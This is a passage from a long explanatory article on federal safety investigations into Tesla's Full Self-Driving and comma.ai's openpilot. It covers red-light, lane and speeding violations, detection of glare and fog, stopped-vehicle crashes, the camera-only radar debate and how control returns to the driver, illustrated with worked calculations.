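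The events in the red-light group vary widely in severity. In each of the six crash reports, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes injured people. The complaints include cars that didn't stop fully, didn't stay stopped for the whole red phase, or showed the wrong signal colour on the screen. A wrong display isn't a traffic violation, and the display may not reflect the information the driving network used.

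At least some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before they drove on. These cars didn't fail because they arrived too fast, and they probably detected something that called for a stop. Why they then drove on is unknown. They could have responded to a green light meant for another lane, or followed a neighbouring car, since a cloned policy may learn to go when other cars go. But a modular system whose map lists the wrong light could also stop and then drive on, so this behaviour doesn't show which kind of system was driving.

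The reports about opposing lanes describe cars crossing into oncoming traffic during or after a turn, crossing a double yellow line while driving straight, or trying to enter a road the wrong way despite the signs. In some of these incidents, the driver seems to have had little warning or chance to intervene.

Crash reports make up 4 of the 11 reports about turn lanes, but only 2 of the 22 about opposing lanes. Tesla has to report crashes, whereas owners choose whether to complain about a near miss, and they are presumably more likely to do so if the car swerved towards oncoming traffic. The higher share of crashes among the turn-lane reports therefore doesn't mean that a wrong turn lane is more dangerous than oncoming traffic.

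NHTSA lists a few first-hand media reports: a long-term MotorTrend review, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla and Waymo, and a Forbes test drive. They help describe the failures but can't be used to measure how common they are, because each covers only what happened to a particular journalist.

In an unverified 2024 complaint to NHTSA, a Tesla owner in Houston said that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals" and that the car went through red lights and stopped at green ones, according to a Reuters report in the insurance magazine Carrier Management. The owner also said that Tesla staff had seen the problem on a test drive, but that the company didn't want to fix or even acknowledge it.

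Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the investigation, though it released an FSD update the same week. Tesla generally says that FSD "will drive you almost anywhere with your active supervision, requiring minimal intervention", and that it does not make the car self-driving. By that standard, the Houston driver should have braked. That may settle who was responsible, but it does not explain why the car allegedly misread the lights.

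### The intersection in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, though NHTSA doesn't say how many. The agency worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police before opening the investigation, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable".

Engineers can test a fault more easily when it recurs at a particular place. They can drive the same approach dozens of times, at different hours and in different lanes, changing one thing at a time, whereas an investigator who repeats a route to look for a random fault will most likely see nothing. They can also compare software versions and check a fix. For example, if the car used to fail on one approach in five, then without a real improvement it would complete 20 clean approaches in a row only about 1% of the time, because $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$.

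The clustering is also evidence in itself. Suppose that 25 red-light failures fell at random on 100,000 equally busy intersections (both the randomness and the number of intersections are invented). The chance that any two of them would share an intersection is roughly

$$\frac{25 \times 24}{2} \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.3\%$$

The true odds are less extreme, because some intersections are busier than others and police who have dealt with one such crash may look harder for the next. But chance is still a poor explanation for what happened at Joppa. Something about the place probably mattered, such as the position of the lamps, the angle of the lanes, low sun or an error in the map.

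NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at the intersection in Joppa, but doesn't say what Tesla did. If Tesla corrected a faulty map entry, the problem may have been local. If it retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, the car could still make the same mistake at other intersections with a similar layout. If it added a special rule for those coordinates, the underlying fault is still there, and Joppa is no longer a good place to test for it.

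### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 3 December, cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The total of 80 is 22 more than two months earlier, and 18 of the additional reports are complaints. Press coverage of the investigation may have prompted some of these complaints, so the increase doesn't show that FSD was getting worse.

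The letter's definition of the alleged defect covers responses to signals, signs and lane markings that may break traffic law, and failures to warn the driver accurately, conspicuously and in time of what the car is about to do. NHTSA could therefore fault the warnings even where it accepts that an attentive driver remained responsible.

Much of the data that NHTSA demanded from Tesla is not public. Tesla has to report how many miles its cars drove each month with FSD engaged and with it not engaged. For each incident, it has to give the FSD version, the map version for that location, and the time between the first alert and the alleged violation.

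For each crash, NHTSA also wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It should show how the system classified the traffic signals, whether the classification was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. It should also show the movement the system planned, what it indicated to the driver, and how the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Tesla has to add an assessment of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

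Such a timeline could distinguish between several explanations for why a car ran a red light. If the system classified the signal as green, the fault lies in perception or in matching lights to lanes. If it correctly recorded a red light but planned to continue, the error occurred between detecting the signal and planning the path, or, in an end-to-end policy, the planned path never depended on the recorded classification. If the system planned to stop and the driver pressed the accelerator, the system may not be at fault.

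NHTSA warned in its letter that an incomplete answer could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million. Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA moved the deadline for ten of its eleven questions from 19 January to 23 February (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 15 January 2026).

Tesla's reasons included the holidays and two other large NHTSA requests due at about the same time. It had also searched its records for words that might describe a traffic violation, and still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day. Tesla said the search had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations. It expected to answer the detailed questions for ten relevant incidents a week. At that rate, 80 separate incidents would take eight weeks.

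In a second memo with the same title, NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to submit vehicle logs, crash-recorder data and video. Tesla expected to finish the underlying list of incidents on 20 February. In a third memo, dated 4 March, NHTSA gave Tesla more time, until 13 April, to report its tests and software changes. By agreement, that part of the answer will cover only FSD (Supervised) and not the history of tests and changes to FSD (Beta).

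Tesla's substantive answers don't appear to be public and may never be. In the parallel investigation of FSD in poor visibility, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response, leaving no public version.

By early December 2026, 14 months after PE25012 opened, there was no sign in the news that NHTSA had upgraded or closed the investigation, or that Tesla had recalled cars because of it. NHTSA could still do either. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency closed its investigation of the remote driving feature after Tesla changed the software, a month after upgrading the visibility investigation.

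### Railway crossings, a stop sign and school zones

Railway crossings are part of PE25012, although NHTSA has published no count of incidents at them. In September 2025, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited a growing number of reported near-collisions at crossings and urged the agency to investigate. NHTSA then included crossings in the scope of its evaluation and named them in the alleged defect in December. But the December letter's summary of what the complaints and reports allege covers red lights, opposing lanes and turn lanes, not crossings. The public evidence in this file is therefore enough to justify investigating crossings, but supports little beyond that. NHTSA asked Tesla to mark every incident that happened at a crossing, so the agency should by now know more about these incidents than the public does.

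A fatal crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, is better documented, but it is unclear whether FSD was involved. State police said a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign on the evening of 6 July 2025 and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died, and the four people in the Tesla were hurt. Local news reports didn't mention any driver-assistance system.

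Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Tesla marked the automation as "Verified Engaged" in the report, meaning it had confirmed from the car's data that the system was active. Lambert concludes that the crash was not the ordinary human error it had seemed to be.

The filing doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows that a driver-assistance system was on but not whether it was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. A car on Autopilot wouldn't be expected to stop at a stop sign unless the driver had also turned on Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control. FSD may therefore have failed, or the driver may have expected Autopilot to do something it wasn't set up to do. Police were still investigating in September 2026.

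The crash doesn't seem to be among the 58 incidents, because NHTSA counted no deaths when it opened the investigation three months later. The car may have been on Autopilot, or NHTSA may not yet have had the report, since Tesla has often filed them late. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA said it was auditing "numerous" Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes. No public source shows whether the Buena Vista report was one of them.

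There is less evidence on speeding in school zones. On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limits in active school zones. The agency opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. It estimated that about 1,000 vehicles are affected (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

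NHTSA counts four incidents and no crashes. Three are social media reports included in the petition, which came with links to three videos. The fourth may be the petition itself, in which case the four aren't independent observations. The agency has 120 days, until about 21 January 2027, to decide on the petition, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. Until then, this isn't a formal defect investigation.

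To establish a violation, a video would have to show the car's speed, the posted limit and evidence that the limit was in force at the time. Many school-zone limits apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes, so a car that can't reliably determine whether the limit applies could speed repeatedly. Speeding was also alleged soon after Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, when Insurance Journal reported that NHTSA was asking the company about online videos that appeared to show one robotaxi using the wrong lane and another speeding.

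Tesla can less easily blame the driver when a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, because a passenger has no duty to supervise the system as an owner using FSD does. If a robotaxi speeds past a school, the question is what the system did and why Tesla allowed it.

### Violations by error and violations by setting

It is often unclear whether a speeding car has malfunctioned. It may have misread the sign, or its maker may let the owner choose to exceed the limit. The "rolling stop" that Tesla withdrew in 2022 was also a setting, and the software performed it as designed. Nothing in PE25012 suggests that Tesla offers a setting for running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic, so those violations are presumably errors.

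Speeding differs from other violations because Tesla lets owners choose a driver profile that changes how fast the car drives. In version 15, choosing a faster profile also cancels the slowdown for speed cameras, according to the release notes that Teslarati reproduces. The slowdown suggests that the car would otherwise sometimes pass cameras above the limit.

According to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the European Transport Safety Council says that two Tesla features, "speed offset" and "contextual max speed", don't follow United Nations or European Union rules. A speed offset adds a chosen margin to the detected limit. The council's objection would apply even if the car read every sign correctly. It wants EU member states to reject both features in an upcoming vote on driver-assistance rules.

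The same article describes a Belgian road test in which the mobility organisation johanna.be tested FSD on streets with a 30 km/h limit. The car was speeding in 55% of cases, at an average of 44 km/h. In 90% of those zones, the screen showed a limit of 50 km/h, even when the system had correctly read a 30 km/h sign moments earlier.

If the driving software used the 50 km/h limit shown on the screen, that mistake alone would explain why the car was speeding at 44 km/h. The system would then have read the sign but lost or overridden that reading, perhaps in favour of outdated map data, though the published figures can't show this. A speed offset set by a tester could also have contributed. The car also sped in 5 of 12 residential zones where children are allowed to play anywhere in the street.

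On Belgian cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists, the car repeatedly tried to overtake. On one drive it tried four times to pass the same cyclist, and the driver stopped every attempt. The car also failed to recognise the speed limit on every cycle street tested, which suggests that it had not identified them as cycle streets. These results come from an advocacy test that Jalopnik reported second-hand, without the number of drives behind each percentage. They are therefore better evidence that the failures occur than of their frequency.

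To tell whether a car exceeded the speed limit because of an error or a setting, an investigator needs the limit the system detected, the profile the driver chose and the car's target speed. A wrong limit suggests an error, while a correct limit and a profile that allows driving above it suggest a setting. If the limit was correct and the profile was meant to respect it, but the target speed was still higher, the policy may have learned to speed from human drivers. In its announcement of version 15, Tesla promises "more natural speed handling in school zones", but human drivers don't always obey the limit there.

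The remedy also depends on the cause. Tesla can remove a setting with an update, as it did with the rolling stop, and anyone can verify that it is gone. To fix a perception error or a learned habit, Tesla has to change the system and then show over many drives that the failure has become rarer.

### What the records cannot show

None of these records gives a rate. PE25012 opened with one report for roughly every 50,000 vehicles, but that ratio is hard to interpret because it depends on how much those vehicles used FSD and how many incidents went unreported. The monthly mileage that NHTSA requested would supply a denominator. Tesla publishes its own mileage statistics, which Senator Markey's office (2026) described as apparently misleading and incomplete in a June letter to NHTSA.

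The number of incidents is also uncertain. In the visibility investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. According to Jalopnik, the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Violations without a crash are even easier to miss. If the system starts to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, the system has still failed, but NHTSA records the incident only if someone complains. The four attempts to overtake the Belgian cyclist would not have appeared in US crash reports.

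Many public crash reports omit the software version because Tesla treats it as confidential. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* describes two filings in which Tesla blacked out the version, the crash narrative and the field about the system's operating area. UA.News' *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida* reports that Tesla withheld the same information about a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, in September 2026. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether the car was running one of Tesla's end-to-end versions or whether a later update has fixed the problem.

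A public crash report that shows only that self-driving software was engaged doesn't establish who controlled the car, because the driver may have overridden the software. In June 2026 a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, which suggests that the self-driving software wasn't to blame, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver "overrode" the system, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes independently of NHTSA.

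Sometimes it is unclear whether the driving system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Because the driver has a reason to blame the car, his account needs to be checked against the logs.

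The public records don't establish that end-to-end learning caused any of these violations. Driving on after a full stop, failing repeatedly at one intersection and stopping at green lights are all consistent with learned shortcuts, but also with bad map data or a light matched to the wrong lane, which can affect a modular system too. Cars from companies other than Tesla also break traffic law. Waymo, for example, had to recall its robotaxi software because cars passed stopped school buses. To show that the learned policy was at fault, investigators would need the software version and the logs, and would have to replay the same approach to the intersection with the light, the map or the neighbouring cars changed.

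## Failures to notice poor visibility and stopped vehicles

PE25012 concerns how FSD responds to lights, signs and lane markings. NHTSA's other large investigation of the system examines cars that kept driving when glare, fog or dust had degraded the camera image. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the driver got no alert or got one only just before impact. Degradation detection is supposed to prevent this by detecting when visibility is too poor for the sensors and warning the driver.

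### Why a blinded network still produces a path

A neural network is a fixed series of calculations. It multiplies and adds pixel values using weights set in training, and outputs a path. It outputs a path even when the image is completely white. The network has no way to signal poor visibility unless developers add an output for it and train the network to use it.

As in the stop-sign example, a squared-error loss favours the average of what human drivers did in situations that looked similar. A clear image matches only a few situations, but a nearly white one could show almost any road, so the best prediction moves towards the average of ordinary driving. If the network also receives the car's speed, that average is roughly to continue at the same speed. Emergency braking is so rare in recorded drives that it hardly affects the average.

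Recorded drives can train a policy to keep driving when its camera is blinded, because the human driver doesn't look through that camera. When low sun washes out the image, the driver may lower the visor, see the road well and continue at 30 metres per second. Behaviour cloning on that recording trains the policy to drive normally when the image is useless. Drives in fog can instead train it to slow down, because the human also sees badly and slows down. Tesla hasn't published how often either case occurs in its training data.

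A network can be highly confident in its output even when the camera image is poor. Suppose a network estimates the probability that the lane ahead is clear, and one highway frame in 200 contains a stopped vehicle (an invented figure). If the image holds no information, the correct estimate is the base rate, 99.5% clear. A network that gives this estimate is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't detect a stopped vehicle.

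The network may also be poorly calibrated on images unlike anything in training. Networks commonly turn a raw score $z_k$ for each option into a probability with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, scores of 2 and 0 give the first a probability of 88%. If a strange image doubles the scores to 4 and 0, that probability rises to 98%, even though the network has no more information about the road.

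### How a car can detect that it sees badly

The most direct way to detect poor visibility is an image-quality classifier, a network trained on images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. Tesla seems to use something like this. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how many training examples for its "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker" detectors showed fog, glare or dust, and where the company set the cut-off for an alarm.

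A classifier of this kind has to consider the car's speed and which part of the image is degraded, as well as the image's general look. In uniform fog, the contrast of an object falls with distance $d$ as $C = C_0 e^{-\beta d}$, where $\beta$ measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists set the limit of visibility at about 5% of the original contrast, or $d \approx 3/\beta$. If that limit is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, so the nearby road can look fine. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, which leaves 25 metres, less than a second of driving, to recognise an obstacle and react. At half the speed, it needs only about 19 metres to stop. An image that is good enough for driving in town can therefore be far too poor for a motorway. Glare may ruin only 2% of the pixels but still hide the car ahead.

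Developers can also train several networks on the same recordings from different random starting points and compare their outputs. On a familiar road, five networks might plan speeds of 29, 30, 30, 31 and 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On a degraded image, they might plan 8, 30, 22, 31 and 14 m/s, with a standard deviation of 8.9. This larger spread can trigger an alert. The method needs no labelled examples of fog, but it multiplies the computation. It also fails when all the networks have learned the same error from the recordings, such as continuing to drive when the image turns white, because their outputs will then be similar.

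Another approach measures how far an image lies from the training data. The software takes the network's internal features $f$ for the current image and compares them with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features over the training set:

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

A large $D$ means that the image is unusual, but an unusual image can be easy to see, such as one of a carnival float in bright sunshine. Sun glare is common, and a fleet as large as Tesla's must have recorded a lot of it, so a frame washed out by glare may lie close to the training data. NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation", so this method is a poor choice for the conditions under investigation.

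A car with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can check the camera against a sensor that fails in different circumstances. If the radar detects a large object 60 metres ahead and the camera network's output shows an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. Without another sensor, the software can still compare the network's current output with its recent output. If a car that was 40 metres ahead a moment ago disappears from the output without leaving the lane, the software can flag a possible camera failure. This check works only for vehicles that the network has already detected.

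### Choosing when to raise the alarm

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the car alerts the driver. Consider 100,000 stretches of driving, each ten seconds long, or about 278 hours in total. In 200 of them the camera is effectively blind. With invented but plausible detection rates, three thresholds might perform like this:

| Threshold | Blind stretches caught | Blind stretches missed | False alarms | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
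|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 80 | 50 | 0.2 | 71% |
| Medium | 170 | 30 | 499 | 1.8 | 25% |
| Low | 194 | 6 | 2,994 | 10.8 | 6% |

The low threshold misses only 3% of the blind stretches, but it interrupts the driver about every five and a half minutes, nearly always with a false alarm. Only 3% of clear stretches trigger one, but the alarms are frequent because clear stretches outnumber blind ones by about 500 to 1.

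The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the camera is blind, $c_M$ the cost of missing it and $c_F$ the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is worthwhile if $p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F$, that is, if

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should alert the driver once the probability of a real problem reaches about 0.1%. But this calculation doesn't account for the way each false alarm gives the driver another reason to ignore the next alert. If the car also brakes on a false alarm, it may surprise the driver behind. Developers can filter out brief flashes of sun between trees by making the car wait for two seconds of bad images before it raises the alarm, but at 30 m/s it travels 60 metres in that time.

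NHTSA is asking whether Tesla handled this trade-off badly. It has asked for a list of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections or needless braking related to poor visibility. For each change, Tesla must give the counts of correct and missed detections and describe any trade-offs it observed. The agency also wants to know why a 2024 change turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers should show whether it accepted more failures to detect poor visibility in return for fewer nuisance alerts, which the questions alone don't establish.

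### The FSD visibility investigation

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 because of four crashes. In one, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3 cars, and a report on one of these crashes alleged an injury, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

NHTSA closed this phase on 18 March 2026. By then the count had reached nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured, according to the closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In it, the agency concludes that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred".

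Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in similar conditions in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's description applies only to these additional crashes, though news reports tend to apply it to all nine. In the additional crashes, the degradation detector also failed to warn the driver in time that FSD might not detect a vehicle.

Tesla introduced its degradation detector in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, if the cars had already had the update, it "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference to the other six.

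NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed PE24031. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, partly because the new file includes 2025 and 2026 models. NHTSA gave its reasons in a second summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and extended its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. These could help show whether the update works, but only if NHTSA can establish which cars had it. In March, the agency didn't know when Tesla had released the update or to which vehicles.

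Nine is probably an undercount because Tesla's data and labelling are limited. For example, if an engineer searched the logs for crashes in which the car recorded poor visibility, the search would miss the most important crashes, those in which the detector failed to notice the glare.

The file provides little evidence about end-to-end learning. Like PE25012, it covers both FSD (Beta) and FSD (Supervised), and the public summaries give no software version for any crash. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, before Tesla began releasing version 12, its first end-to-end version, to customers in early 2024, so that car was most likely running older software with more hand-written planning. The degradation detector also seems to be a separate component, so its failures don't show that training the driving network as a whole was the mistake.

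### What NHTSA wants to know next

NHTSA sent its letter about EA26002 on 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. In the letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle can't clear on its own. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside this definition because the car has wipers and headlights.

Much of the letter concerns timing. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare once it is in view, how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. A single figure for warning time would not distinguish a system that recognises fog late from one that recognises it early but delays the alert. For each crash, NHTSA also asks about "Non-Driver Facing" alerts, which would show that the software had detected a problem without telling the driver.

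NHTSA suspects that some of the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. It therefore asks Tesla to assess 15 public statements, mostly by Tesla or Elon Musk on X. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes either statement has less reason to take over when the view gets worse.

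The July letter appears to be the latest substantive public step in the case. NHTSA's ten newest investigations, the latest dated 19 November 2026, include no further file on FSD in poor visibility, though a change in the status of EA26002 might not appear there. In *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* (2022), about an earlier Tesla investigation, Krisher of the Associated Press reported that NHTSA usually decides within a year of such an upgrade whether to seek a recall or close the case. On that schedule, NHTSA would decide on EA26002 by March 2027.

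### Why stopped vehicles are hard to detect

That earlier investigation concerned repeated crashes in which cars on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs. Some of those cars probably had working radar, since Tesla didn't start dropping it until 2021. Driver-assistance systems have trouble with stopped vehicles even in clear weather, and radar doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

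Radar measures distance and closing speed very well, but closing speed does not distinguish a stopped car from other stationary objects straight ahead. For a car travelling at $v$, a stationary object at an angle $\theta$ from its path has a closing speed of $v\cos\theta$. Straight ahead, that is $v$, whether the object is a stopped lorry, a sign above the road or a metal plate in the surface. A moving car stands out clearly because its closing speed is different. If the radar car travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 25 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s, compared with 30 m/s for stationary objects straight ahead.

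The radar needs a precise direction to separate them, and conventional automotive radar is coarse. A beam two degrees wide covers about 5 metres at a distance of 150 metres, which is wider than a lane. Vertical resolution is often worse, so the radar may not distinguish a lorry from the bridge above it. A car that braked for every such return would brake for bridges, so many systems ignore stationary returns at high speed unless a camera confirms them.

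A camera network can in principle recognise a stopped car by its shape, but it has to do so while the car is still small in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 12 pixels wide at 150 metres. If the system's own car approaches at 30 m/s, that width grows to 15 pixels after one second, whereas a car travelling ahead at the same speed would stay at 12. This three-pixel growth is the main visual sign that the distance is shrinking. If the approaching car needs 75 metres to brake, the system has only two and a half seconds to detect this growth.

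Training on human drives makes it harder for a network to learn to respond to stopped vehicles. On a motorway, nearly every vehicle ahead is moving, so a network can predict recorded driving very well even if it treats everything ahead as moving traffic. Human drivers also tend to see a parked police car early and change lanes, so the logs contain few examples of a car braking hard for a stopped vehicle in its own lane.

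### The comma.ai crashes

On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai (PE26007) over five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that two of the crashes killed three people and four injured another 11. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* gives 14 injuries, but that figure includes the three deaths.

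The investigation covers an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices, as well as the openpilot software. Based on an early reading of the data, NHTSA says openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This wording doesn't specify whether the network missed the vehicles or the system detected them but didn't brake enough. The agency has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but not necessarily in all five.

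Lambert found that four of the five crash reports appear in NHTSA's public data. One describes a fatal crash in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, where a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped first-responder vehicle on a highway. In its report, comma.ai wrote that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. This is possible because openpilot is open source and anyone can install a modified version.

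If so, the crash is weaker evidence against the driving policy that comma.ai releases, but it is still relevant. A modified version may keep the original network and change only the limits on braking, or it may replace the network. NHTSA would have to recover the code from the device to find out, and comma.ai has an interest in the answer. The five cars also may not have had the same sensors or brakes, since TechRadar reports that the device works with more than 350 models from 27 carmakers.

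The company advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that can drive for hours without intervention, but its fine print requires the driver to be alert and ready to take over at all times. Alertness matters most when a stopped vehicle appears after a long stretch of faultless driving, as in two 2024 crashes the NTSB investigated, in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars on highways.

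### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla removed the front radar from new cars in 2021 and switched it off in older ones. Musk argued that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be enough, and claimed that radar had become a source of error. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which he wrote that the probability of safety would be higher "with pure vision than vision+radar, not lower".

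The claim about error is more reasonable than it may sound, but it depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to an obstacle with a standard error of 2 metres and a radar with one of 4 metres, and that their errors are independent. The best combination gives each sensor a weight proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, here 0.8 and 0.2, and its error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1/2^2 + 1/4^2}} \approx 1.8 \text{ metres}$$

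This is slightly better than the camera alone. If the software wrongly gives both sensors equal weight, the error rises to 2.2 metres, and the car would do better without radar. A false radar return from a bridge can do more harm than this model indicates, because it may cause the car to brake unnecessarily.

If fog increases the camera's error to 20 metres while the radar's stays at 4, the best combination of the two has an error of 3.9 metres. But if the software keeps its clear-weather weights, the error is 16 metres, and most of the benefit of the radar disappears. A car with radar therefore still needs degradation detection to detect when it should stop relying on the camera.

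Critics of Tesla's choice start from Musk's concession, reported by Electrek from the same messages, that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. Musk maintained that no such radar existed, but Electrek says it did exist and is now widely available. Such radar measures direction much more finely, which also makes it easier to tell a stopped lorry from a bridge. Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

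Jalopnik argues that the conditions that impair FSD's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. This is broadly right for radar, but it overstates how well lidar works in fog and dust, which also scatter laser light. The comparison with human eyes is also incomplete, because a dazzled driver can lower the visor, move their head or slow down, and usually knows that they can't see. The nine crashes raise the question of whether FSD detected that its cameras couldn't see well.

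Tesla has said that a camera improvement called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description. If the network receives less processed sensor values, as the name suggests, it may recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it can't recover detail from pixels that the sun has saturated, or contrast that fog or dust has removed before the light reaches the lens.

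Tesla also points to its overall safety record, reporting 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, according to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026). Its manually driven cars with active safety features average about 2.1 million miles, which is a fairer comparison than the US average of 699,000.

Such averages barely reflect how FSD performs in poor visibility. If, hypothetically, 0.5% of FSD miles involved severe glare or fog, and collisions were ten times as common on those miles, the overall collision rate would be only 4.5% higher than if those miles were as safe as the rest. Drivers may also switch FSD off when visibility worsens, which would remove some of the most dangerous miles from its record.

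Tesla gave NHTSA an internal paper titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek infers that the paper almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of cases that radar detects and cameras miss. That is a plausible guess from the title, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA seems to know what the paper contains. NHTSA has requested the test records behind it, along with any validation in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. It has also asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

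## How control returns to the driver, and whether the driver can take it

A warning that the cameras have a poor view helps only if the driver can still act on it. That depends on how the car returns control and how much road is left when it does. The partial automation on sale today can return control to the driver in several ways.

| How control passes | What the car does | What the driver notices |
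|---|---|---|
| Warned request | Keeps driving while it asks for hands or eyes | Lights, chimes or vibration, with seconds to spare |
| Late request | Detects a hazard, may start to brake, and asks for help | An alert that leaves too little time to avoid the hazard |
| Sudden end of control | Stops steering or controlling its speed at once | An alert at the same moment, or only a change in the car's motion |
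| Unnoticed override | Stops steering after the driver moves the wheel, but holds its speed | A car that still seems to be driving itself |
| Stop in a live lane | Brakes to a standstill among moving traffic | Perhaps earlier alerts, then traffic approaching from behind |
| Silent failure | Keeps driving, but wrongly | No alert at all |

A disengagement is unannounced when the takeover request comes late, the system suddenly stops driving, or the driver overrides it without noticing. In a silent failure, the car does not hand over control, so the driver has to take it without being prompted.

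### The time budget at 65 mph

At 65 mph, a car travels about 29 metres in one second. Suppose it is approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$, and the driver takes $t$ seconds to respond and then brakes at $a$. The distance $D$ and the warning time $T$ that the driver needs are

$$D = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad T = \frac{D}{v} = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

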